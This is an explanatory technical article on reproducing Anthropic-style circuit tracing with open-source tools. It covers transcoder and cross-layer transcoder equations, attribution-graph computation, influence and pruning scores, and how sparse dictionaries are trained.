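# Reproducing circuit tracing and attribution graphs for language models with open-source tools

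## What does it mean to reproduce an attribution analysis?

Circuit tracing is a technique for explaining how a language model arrived at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can follow. The researcher replaces parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret, runs a single prompt, and draws a graph of how those units influenced one another and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the technique in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not publish their weights (the trained numbers that fix a model's behaviour), so researchers elsewhere have rebuilt the technique for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Even a completely successful rebuild can leave Anthropic's own findings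 unchecked, so it matters exactly what a given group has repeated.

### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. One of the models that Ameisen and colleagues studied represents the acronym "NDAG" as a special token that switches capitals on, followed by "n" and "dag". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes a result and adds it back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model from the "NDAG" example assigned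 "basketball" a probability of 65%.

Two types of layer write to the stream. Attention layers carry information between token positions. Each contains several attention heads. A head computes an attention pattern (how much weight each earlier token gets), then copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices are its neurons.

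The nonlinear function makes tracing hard. If a computation consists only of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, we can split its result exactly into contributions from each input. With a nonlinear step in between, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so there is no single obvious way to divide the result among the inputs. Attention patterns and normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters a layer, are also nonlinear.

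### Why neurons make poor units, and what a sparse dictionary is for

Explaining a model neuron by neuron is difficult because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. A researcher therefore learns little from knowing that a neuron was active. A widely held hypothesis, called superposition, is that models have to represent more concepts than they have neurons, and do so by spreading each concept across many neurons. Each concept would then have its own direction in the vector space. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. These directions overlap slightly, but the overlaps do limited harm because any given text involves few concepts at once.

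A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary network that tries to undo this mixing. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form. The dictionary takes a vector of activations $h$ from one place in the model and computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec},$$

where $f$ is a function that allows no negative values and $\tilde{h}'$ is the dictionary's estimate of the activations at some target location. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. There are many more features than there are numbers in $h$, often 32 times as many or more, but training pushes the dictionary to get its estimate right with only a few of them active. Under that pressure a feature tends to settle on something narrow enough for a person to name. The tendency has exceptions. In their graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, Ameisen and colleagues counted among the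 "Michael Jordan" features one that activates more strongly on the word "synergy".

Dictionaries differ in what they read and what they predict. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the same activations it reads, so its features describe the model's state at one point but don't explain how the model computes the next state. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so it can replace the layer, with the nonlinear step contained inside its features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) trained transcoders on models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, and published their code. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts the output of a single layer. Anthropic's method uses cross-layer transcoders (CLTs),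 whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The attribution step was less new. Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their graphs as essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer features, so anyone rebuilding the method in 2025 could start from this earlier public work.

### What an attribution graph shows

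An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model computes one next token for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on them, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Each edge has a number for how strongly one node directly raised or lowered another. In the acronym example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph has paths running from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote a word's first letter to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by shaping the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. A graph is therefore a partial account of the computation, and they treat it as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment.

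### What Anthropic released and what it kept

The March 2025 publication consisted of the methods paper and a companion that applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, in nine case studies on subjects including planning, multilingual processing, hallucination and refusals. For the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes, with 300,000 to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model called 18L and 300,000 to 30 million on Haiku. To help others replicate the work, they published training guidance that covered the loss functions, initialisation and estimates of the compute required for two open-weight Gemma models. They also published pseudocode for pruning, which cuts a graph down to its influential parts, and released code for the interactive interface under the permissive MIT licence. The released interface is a reduced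 version of the one Anthropic's researchers used, and the paper lists the missing analysis tools for anyone who wants to rebuild them. They also put many finished graphs online, so readers can examine Anthropic's evidence and dispute a label or a grouping even if they can't regenerate the graphs.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), published on 29 May, announced circuit-tracer, an open library for computing attribution graphs on open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where users can generate and explore graphs without writing code. The first examples came from two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project. According to a joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen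 and colleagues from five organisations, the first version of the library used PLTs, and support for CLTs came later. PLTs are a simpler kind of dictionary than the CLTs used in the published research.

Neither release included the weights of 18L or Haiku, the dictionaries trained on them, or the training code. Anthropic did not point out these omissions, but they are apparent from its lists of what it shared. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) address the training code more directly in *CLT-Forge*, which presents an open library for training CLTs. They write that labs such as Anthropic "do not release their proprietary framework". The joint post did include several pre-trained CLTs, but these are for open-weight models.

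### Four kinds of reproduction

Because only some of those pieces are public, "reproducing" an attribution analysis can mean any of four different tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

The easiest way to reproduce an attribution analysis is to rerun released code on released files. A researcher downloads an open-weight model and its dictionaries, loads both into the library and traces a prompt. This requires no training, because the package page of *circuit-tracer* lists ready-made dictionaries for models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. A matching graph confirms that the original output was reported correctly. It can't reveal a mistake in the code or a flaw in the dictionaries, because the second run uses the same ones.

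Reimplementing the method from its published description is a stricter test, since it shows whether the description is complete and whether another programmer's code produces the same results. When Hanna and colleagues began work on circuit-tracer, no public implementation of the algorithm existed. Their library is new code, but it is hardly an independent check, because Lindsey and Ameisen, two lead authors of the original paper, mentored the project and co-authored the article about it. EleutherAI, an open research group, wrote a separate library called Attribute, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its own version internally. A reproduction can also be independent in only part of the pipeline. Draye and colleagues wrote their own software for training dictionaries but used circuit-tracer to compute the graphs from them, so an error in circuit-tracer's attribution code would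 also affect their results.

A third exercise is to look for the same mechanism in a different model. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their own two models and found similar families of features for adding two-digit numbers in both, though those in the smaller model, 18L, were less precise. Outsiders can do the same with open-weight models, and many of Anthropic's test prompts are public. Some groups instead study a behaviour that earlier researchers had already explained by other means. For *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire trained CLTs on GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, and studied how it completes a range of years with a later year. The circuit for this task was already well characterised, which makes it a good test of the method, but it doesn't test what Anthropic reported about Haiku.

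A positive result from a second model is easier to interpret than a negative one. Finding the mechanism again makes the original report more believable and gives some reason to think the mechanism is common among language models. If it does not turn up, the original report may be wrong, the second model may solve the task differently, or the new dictionary may be too small to contain the relevant features. Human judgement adds to the uncertainty. Ameisen and colleagues labelled features by hand because they found human labels more reliable than automated ones, and grouped related features by hand because no automated method they tried was good enough. Whether two graphs are judged to show the same mechanism therefore depends partly on who grouped the features.

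The last possibility is to check the original claim on the original model, which outsiders cannot do because the weights are closed. For the same reason, they cannot rerun Anthropic's own graphs, which also require dictionaries they do not have. Paid API access does not help, because the method needs the activations inside every layer, a backward pass through the network, and the ability to alter a layer's output midway. An outsider who obtained Haiku's weights would still have to train a dictionary of comparable size before tracing anything.

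Even a cruder check, sending Haiku the published prompts and comparing its answers, has become harder. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and requests to a retired model fail. That date applies to platforms that Anthropic operates; Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules. The same page lists researchers' loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement. Anthropic has separately committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so its staff could still repeat the Haiku experiments or let someone else do so. The commitment may not cover 18L, which was a research model. For now, the claims about both models rest on experiments that Anthropic itself ran and published.

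### The parts of the pipeline

Outsiders can still rebuild the whole procedure on a model they are able to open. In order, the parts are these:

1. **A model**: the researcher needs a model whose internal activations software can both read and change.
2. **Activations**: the researcher runs that model over a large body of text and records, or computes on the fly, what enters and leaves its MLP layers.
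3. **Trained dictionaries**: from these records a training program fits PLTs or a CLT, unless someone has already published suitable ones.
4. **Attribution code**: for a chosen prompt, the code computes how much each token, active feature and error node directly contributes to later features and to the logits.
5. **Pruning**: a second program removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.
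6. **Feature descriptions**: a person or a language model looks at the texts on which each feature is most active and writes a short label for it.
7. **An interface**: the researcher follows paths through the graph on screen and merges features with similar roles into groups called supernodes.
8. **Intervention tests**: the researcher sets chosen features to new values in the running model and compares the change in later features and in the output with what the graph predicts.

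## How is an attribution graph computed?

Once trained transcoders are available for a model, tracing a prompt is mostly linear algebra. The remaining steps depend on choices that another group has to copy to produce comparable graphs.

### The transcoder equations

A per-layer transcoder applies the general dictionary formula to the vector $x^\ell$ that enters the MLP of layer $\ell$ at one token position:

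$$a^\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell + b_{enc}^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = W_{dec}^\ell\, a^\ell + b_{dec}^\ell.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's true output $y^\ell$. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al.) uses this form. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of $W_{enc}$, and a decoder vector, which is a column of $W_{dec}$. The dot product of the encoder vector with $x^\ell$ determines how strongly the feature activates. The transcoder multiplies the decoder vector by this activation and adds the result to its estimate.

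A cross-layer transcoder also has one encoder per layer, but each feature gets a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. Ameisen and colleagues define it as

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold learned for each feature, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The equations omit the bias terms $b$ to follow the original CLT. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits them from its own CLT for the same reason. In a three-layer model, the estimate for layer 3 is $W_{dec}^{1\to3}a^1 + W_{dec}^{2\to3}a^2 + W_{dec}^{3\to3}a^3$, so features from all three layers help reconstruct one MLP's output. A CLT for a model with $L$ MLP layers therefore needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, while PLTs need $L$. The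 research model 18L has MLPs in 17 of its 18 layers, so a CLT for it needs 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for PLTs.

### The replacement model

The replacement model substitutes these estimates for the MLP outputs in every layer at once. Its attention layers run as usual, computing their patterns from the modified residual stream. This is a hard test for the transcoders because they were trained on the original model's activations, but after the first substitution their inputs include errors from earlier layers, and these errors compound from layer to layer.

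Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model and the original model had the same most likely next token. With their largest CLT for 18L, which has 10 million features, the two models agreed on 50% of the test prompts. For these prompts, they sampled short sequences at random from the Pile, an open collection of training text, excluding its books. They kept only those for which 18L predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, a limit meant to remove "boring" tokens.

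Because of that selection, the 50% figure does not estimate the match rate on ordinary text. The sample excludes tokens that 18L predicts with high confidence, on which a replacement model would probably do better, and tokens that 18L predicted incorrectly. The figure is still useful for comparing dictionaries on the same prompts. It rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs.

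### The local replacement model

A stand-in that departs from the original on half of such prompts is a weak basis for explaining any particular answer. For the graphs themselves, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more constrained version, the local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. The program first runs the original model on the prompt and records its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators (the numbers by which each layer divides the stream to rescale it) and its MLP outputs. It then holds the patterns and denominators at their recorded values, and adds to each transcoder estimate an error vector

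$$e_c^\ell = y_c^\ell - \hat{y}_c^\ell$$

for every token position $c$ and layer $\ell$. With these corrections, every activation and every logit equals that of the original model exactly.

The equality holds however bad the transcoders are. Even a transcoder that always output zero would satisfy it, because the error vector would contain the entire MLP output. A dictionary's quality should therefore be judged by how much of the MLP output the error vectors supply, not by exact agreement on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They test separately whether the original model uses the same mechanism.

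Freezing is what makes the effects between features linear. At position $c$, an attention head outputs

$$\sum_{c'} \alpha_{c,c'}\, W_{OV}\, x_{c'},$$

where $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix and $\alpha_{c,c'}$ is the weight that the head gives to the earlier position $c'$. Suppose a feature adds a vector $\delta$ to the stream at a position with weight 0.8. The head passes on $0.8\,W_{OV}\,\delta$. But the weights themselves depend on the stream, so $\delta$ may also move the 0.8 to some other value, and this second effect is not proportional to $\delta$. Once the pattern is frozen, only the first effect remains, and doubling $\delta$ doubles it. Normalisation works the same way. It divides the stream by a number computed from the stream, and if that number stays fixed, the division is just multiplication by a constant.

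The MLP's nonlinear function doesn't need to be frozen, because the transcoder has replaced it. Each feature's output is its activation times a fixed decoder vector, which is linear in the activation. The only nonlinear step left is the JumpReLU, which turns each feature's preactivation into its activation. The preactivation is therefore a linear function of the token embeddings, the error vectors and the activations of earlier features. This linearity depends on freezing the attention patterns, so the graph cannot show why a head attended to one position rather than another.

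### Nodes and edges

Each feature node belongs to a single token position, so a feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes. By default, Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library creates output nodes for the ten most likely tokens or for the tokens that make up 95% of the probability, whichever set is smaller. Embedding nodes, which represent the input tokens, and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path traced backwards from an output ends at one or the other.

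An edge runs from a source $s$, at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, to a target $t$, at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. For two features its weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the decoder vector it uses to write to layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the encoder vector of the target. The frozen Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ describes how a small change in the residual stream at the source's position changes the stream at the target's position and layer when attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs are held constant. It is a sum over every route between the two. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector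 unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by that head's $\alpha\,W_{OV}$. The outer sum is needed because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers before the target reads.

For example, suppose a source feature in layer 2 has activation 2, and the target feature is in layer 5 at the same position. The source writes to layers 2, 3 and 4, and the dot products of its three decoder vectors with the target's encoder vector are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. These add up to 0.6, so the edge weight, ignoring attention, is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. With PLTs, the source would have only one decoder vector, so there would be only one dot product.

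For edges from embedding and error nodes, the embedding or error vector replaces the activation and decoder vectors, and there is no sum over layers. For edges to an output token, the residual stream direction used to compute that token's logit replaces the encoder vector.

Because everything between the nodes is linear, a feature's incoming edges add up to its preactivation, apart from a constant if the dictionary has biases. For example, if a feature's preactivation is 3 and one incoming edge is 1.2, removing that direct contribution would lower the preactivation in the local replacement model to 1.8.

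### Why one backward pass per target is enough

A graph has far too many edges to compute them one at a time. The formula offers a way out, because the product of the Jacobian and the encoder vector does not depend on which source feature is under consideration. Write

$$g_{c,\ell} = J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

This vector is the gradient of the target's preactivation with respect to the stream at position $c$ and layer $\ell$. A backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients during training, produces $g_{c,\ell}$ for all positions and layers in one sweep. The program starts it at the target, with the encoder vector as its input. Every incoming edge is then a cheap product:

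$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} g_{c_s,\ell}.$$

During the sweep, the software applies a stop-gradient to the attention patterns, the denominators and the MLP outputs, treating them as constants. The stop at the MLP outputs matters most for the meaning of an edge, because without it the gradient would run back through earlier MLPs and mix direct effects with effects that pass through other features. The graph represents those indirect effects as chains of separate edges.

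Computing the graph takes one backward pass for each feature and output node, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of active features. A CLT like those Ameisen and colleagues trained has on the order of a hundred active features per token. A twenty-token prompt would then have around 2,000 feature nodes and need about 2,000 passes, which would cover up to two million pairs of features.

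For longer prompts, the program can compute only part of the graph. It starts from the outputs and keeps a queue of the features that seem most influential so far. It repeatedly computes the incoming edges of the features at the front and updates its estimates, stopping after a set number of nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stopped at 7,500 features, partly because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory. During the search, the program treats features it has not yet reached as errors.

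### What came from 2024 and what was new in 2025

For PLT features at the same position, ignoring attention, the edge formula reduces to the source's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues published this expression in 2024 and valued it because it separates the activation, which changes from prompt to prompt, from the dot product, which depends only on trained weights and describes the connection between the two features on any text. They also gave a formula for contributions that pass through an attention head, with the attention patterns held fixed, as in the later method.

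They searched for a circuit greedily, starting at one feature, keeping the strongest contributors, repeating the step for each of those, and merging the resulting paths into a graph. To find out how much such a graph could reveal, they traced randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small without looking at the texts that activated them. Judging from the earlier features feeding it, one feature seemed to fire on a semicolon. Other contributions came from a feature for years on the token just before, a feature for surnames on the token before that, and a feature for an opening parenthesis several tokens back. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in lists of academic citations, and found that they were right when they looked at the texts.

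Ameisen and colleagues list several changes to the method. Cross-layer features combine duplicates that would otherwise recur in many layers. Error nodes represent the part of the computation that the features don't explain. Pruning considers influence across the whole graph, whereas a greedy search can discard a feature that contributes a little to each of many targets but a lot in total. They also built a more powerful interface. The error nodes are probably the most important addition for anyone judging a reproduction, since a graph of features alone doesn't show how much is missing.

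### From edges to total influence

An edge measures a direct effect on one target. To decide what to keep, the program needs to know how much each node matters to the output through all paths together. It takes the absolute value of every edge and divides the edges entering each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, rows stand for targets and columns for sources. The strength of a path is the product of the entries along it, and the total over paths of every length is

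$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series ends because edges only run forward through the model. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output token's row of $B$. If the graph has several output tokens, the program averages their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

A node's influence is also the chance that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each step, the walk chooses an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's normalised weight.

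Taking absolute values discards the sign of each edge. If one source adds 5 to a feature's preactivation and another subtracts 4, the net effect is only 1, but the two sources get 56% and 44% of the influence. A high value therefore shows that a node is important, but not whether it helped or hindered the output. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would produce different influence values from the same graph.

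Consider an invented graph with one token, two features A and B, one error node and one output logit.

| Target | Incoming edges | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| A | token 4 | token 1 |
| B | A 3, token 1, error 1 | A 0.60, token 0.20, error 0.20 |
| Logit | B 4, token 1, error 1 | B 0.67, token 0.17, error 0.17 |

B has an influence of 0.67 on the logit. A acts only through B, so its influence is 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.40. The token influences the logit directly (0.17), through B (0.67 × 0.20 = 0.13), and through A and then B (0.40), for a total of 0.70. The error node influences it directly (0.17) and through B (0.13), for a total of 0.30. These two totals add up to 1 because every backward walk ends at either the token or the error node.

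### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the total influence of the embedding nodes, which is 0.70 in the example. It measures the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features, rather than starting at an error node. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of end-to-end paths that run entirely through features. This description is accurate if the paths are weighted by strength. Counting them equally would give 0.60, because three of the five paths in the example start at the token.

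To compute the completeness score, the program finds the share of each node's normalised input that comes from features or embeddings rather than errors, skipping nodes with no incoming edges. It then averages these shares, weighting each by the node's influence on the output. In the example, the shares are 1 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.83 for the logit. Their weights are 0.40, 0.67 and 1 (the logit's weight is its probability, taken here as 1), so the completeness score is about 0.85.

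The completeness score gives partial credit, so a feature that gets four fifths of its input from other features scores 0.80 regardless of what happened further back. The replacement score counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt. The two scores can differ widely, as a pair of graphs from Ameisen and colleagues shows. For a prompt that 18L completes with "telephone", the CLT graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from PLTs with the same number of features has 0.78 and 0.37. The two dictionaries explain individual nodes almost equally well, but much less of the PLT graph traces back to the prompt.

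Path length is a likely reason. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. If a fifth of the influence went to errors at every step, 64% would remain after two steps and 41% after four.

A score depends on the prompts as well as the dictionary. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* reports that both scores rose with the number of turns on 300 held-out conversations, but does not establish why. The first token can also distort the result because GPT-2 gives it an unusually large vector. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put an end-of-sequence marker in front of each prompt and excluded that marker from attribution before comparing replacement scores.

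Neuronpedia uses the same two names for stricter scores. According to the glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), its scores for a subgraph count only the features that the user has grouped, so a hand-made summary will usually score lower than the graph it came from. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their simplified diagrams because these often leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that indicates that the prompt is a maths problem.

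### Pruning

The program then prunes the graph by influence in two rounds. In the first, it keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence. In the second, it recalculates influence on the smaller graph and scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's normalised weight by the influence of its target. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they make up about 98% of the total score. These defaults typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

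To measure the effect of pruning, Ameisen and colleagues recompute the scores with the removed nodes counted as errors. Suppose pruning removes A in the example. Its 60% share of B's input moves to the error node, which now supplies 80% of that input. The token keeps its direct path (0.17) and its path through B (0.13), so the replacement score drops from 0.70 to 0.30. Completeness falls less, from 0.85 to 0.58. Pruning lowers both scores without making the transcoder any worse, so dictionaries should not be compared using scores from a pruned graph for one and an unpruned graph for the other.

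Whether A is pruned depends on how the rule treats the node that takes the running total past the threshold. The influences of the token, B, A and the error node are 0.70, 0.67, 0.40 and 0.30, so the running total passes 80% at A. The published pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold, so it drops A. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the rule as taking the smallest set of top nodes that reaches the threshold, which would keep A. The two rules differ by at most one node, which hardly matters in a graph with thousands of nodes.

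Another line of the pseudocode needs correcting before use. It computes $B$ times the vector of output probabilities, but the matrix is set up with targets as rows, so this product is the influence of the output nodes on everything else, which is zero. The probabilities have to multiply $B$ from the left to give the weighted average of the output rows that the paper's text describes.

The thresholds themselves are, as Ameisen and colleagues admit, arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep important paths while leaving a graph that a person can read. The choice makes a large difference, as their figures for one acronym prompt ("The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG") show:

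| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 reduces completeness very little. Pruning from 55 to 27 reduces it by another 0.12, even though the graph was already small. Other groups use other settings. Hanna and colleagues' usage example for circuit-tracer keeps 95% of edge influence instead of 98%, and the pipeline in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* keeps features up to 95% of cumulative influence, typically cutting their number from 600–5,000 to 200–700.

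A researcher can also get a small graph by training a sparser dictionary, which has fewer active features. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two methods by pruning graphs from GPT-2 dictionaries of different sparsity to different degrees. At a given final size, moderately sparse dictionaries with moderate pruning gave the best replacement scores. The team estimates that a dictionary should have about five to ten times as many active features per token as the researcher wants in the finished graph.

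## How are the sparse dictionaries trained, and which design works best?

Tracing a prompt requires a trained dictionary, and a poor dictionary limits every graph drawn from it. In published comparisons, CLTs perform modestly better than PLTs of about the same size. The results differ on which activation function is best, probably in part because some functions need much more tuning than others.

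### Preparing the data

Researchers train the dictionaries on text similar to the model's own training data. Ameisen and colleagues used pretraining text alone for 18L, which had only been pretrained, and added finetuning data for Haiku. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers, using a 5:2:1 mix of pretraining text, written-out reasoning and instruction-following examples.

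The program records each MLP's input and output on this text, which for Qwen3-8B-Base means 72 vectors per token. The dictionary learns to predict the MLP's recorded output, so the text doesn't need labels.

Most programs then shuffle the tokens, since neighbouring tokens come from the same text and resemble one another. Zhuo and colleagues sampled 512 tokens from each sequence, kept a pool of 163,840, and drew batches from it at random. It is unclear how much shuffling matters. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without it, while Lindsey and colleagues found that omitting it made training less stable but had little effect on the final dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that large batches reduce the need for shuffling.

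The activations also need a common scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) rescales the whole dataset by a single constant so that the average vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in each vector. A given sparsity setting then has roughly the same effect in models of different sizes. Without a common scale, the same setting can produce very different levels of sparsity, as in *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image-generation models. Its transcoders for two models had the same sparsity coefficient, but feature activations were about ten times smaller in the second model, so the penalty restrained them less. The image-stream transcoders had 137–584 active features per token in the first model and 867–2,986 in the second.

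### The loss function

At each step, the training program runs the dictionary on a batch of tokens, computes a loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. For a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\!\left(c\,\left\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\right\| a_i^\ell\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of features per layer and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one long vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for active features, without which training would use as many as it could. The penalty includes the decoder's length to close a loophole. If it depended on the activation alone, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would lower the penalty and leave the output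 unchanged.

Ideally, the penalty would count active features directly, since that count, L0, is what the researcher wants to keep low. But a count doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it gives the training program no direction in which to move. An older substitute, the L1 penalty, adds up the activations themselves. It charges strong features more than weak ones and so pushes all activations below their proper values, a problem known as shrinkage. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues described the tanh penalty as a replacement in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research site. With $c = 4$, the value in Anthropic's recipe, the two penalties compare as follows:

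| Activation × decoder length | L1 penalty | Tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Above about 0.5, the tanh penalty is nearly constant at 1 per active feature. A larger $c$ brings the penalty closer to a true count of active features, but its slope then vanishes at smaller values, so it can no longer switch off a feature that is already strong. A smaller $c$ makes it behave more like L1.

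The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes feature activity relative to reconstruction error. Anthropic's recipe raises it steadily from zero during training, to a suggested final value of 20. Draye and colleagues used 2 for GPT-2 and 12 for Llama-3.2-1B, both with a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0002. In their GPT-2 run, the average number of active features fell about a thousandfold as $\lambda$ rose, while reconstruction improved early on and then got worse. An increase in error late in training may therefore be an expected effect of the schedule.

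In Ameisen and colleagues' well-funded runs, the largest CLT for 18L had a normalised error of about 11.5% with 88 active features per token, after about 3 billion tokens of training. The largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7% with 235 active features, after about 16 billion tokens. These feature counts are totals across all layers. Anyone comparing L0 values should check whether they are totals or per-layer figures, since the 360 active features per token in Zhuo and colleagues' main experiments come to only 10 per layer.

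### Choosing an activation function

The activation function determines which features count as active. ReLU keeps every positive value, however small, so training needs a sparsity penalty to push unneeded features to zero.

JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold, which is hard to train because changing it slightly has no effect unless a value lies exactly at the threshold. The true gradient is therefore almost always zero. Training instead uses a substitute gradient, called a straight-through estimator, which treats the threshold as having a smooth effect on values near it. Google DeepMind's original method uses this gradient to adjust only the thresholds, while Anthropic uses it to adjust all the dictionary's weights.

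That small change seems to help. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a researcher in the MATS training programme says the original method looked broken for roughly the first billion tokens, with L0 barely responding to the penalty. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded whenever the coefficient changed, and training needed far fewer tokens. This is one person's experience with SAEs, so it is only indirect evidence that the recipe works for transcoders.

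TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty and the researcher chooses L0 in advance. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, with an average of $k$ per token. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with feature values of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 1 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which gives the first token three features and the second token one.

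BatchTopK has a drawback when a researcher traces a single prompt, because there is no batch across which to compare activations. Each feature then needs a fixed threshold, usually estimated by averaging the feature's smallest surviving activation over many training batches. Batches in which the feature never fired are left out, so the estimate comes from the batches in which it was most active and is too high. In Zhuo and colleagues' test, the average number of active features fell from 360 in training to 289 in use, and the unexplained variance (the share of variation in the MLP outputs that the dictionary misses) rose from 27.0% to 29.0%.

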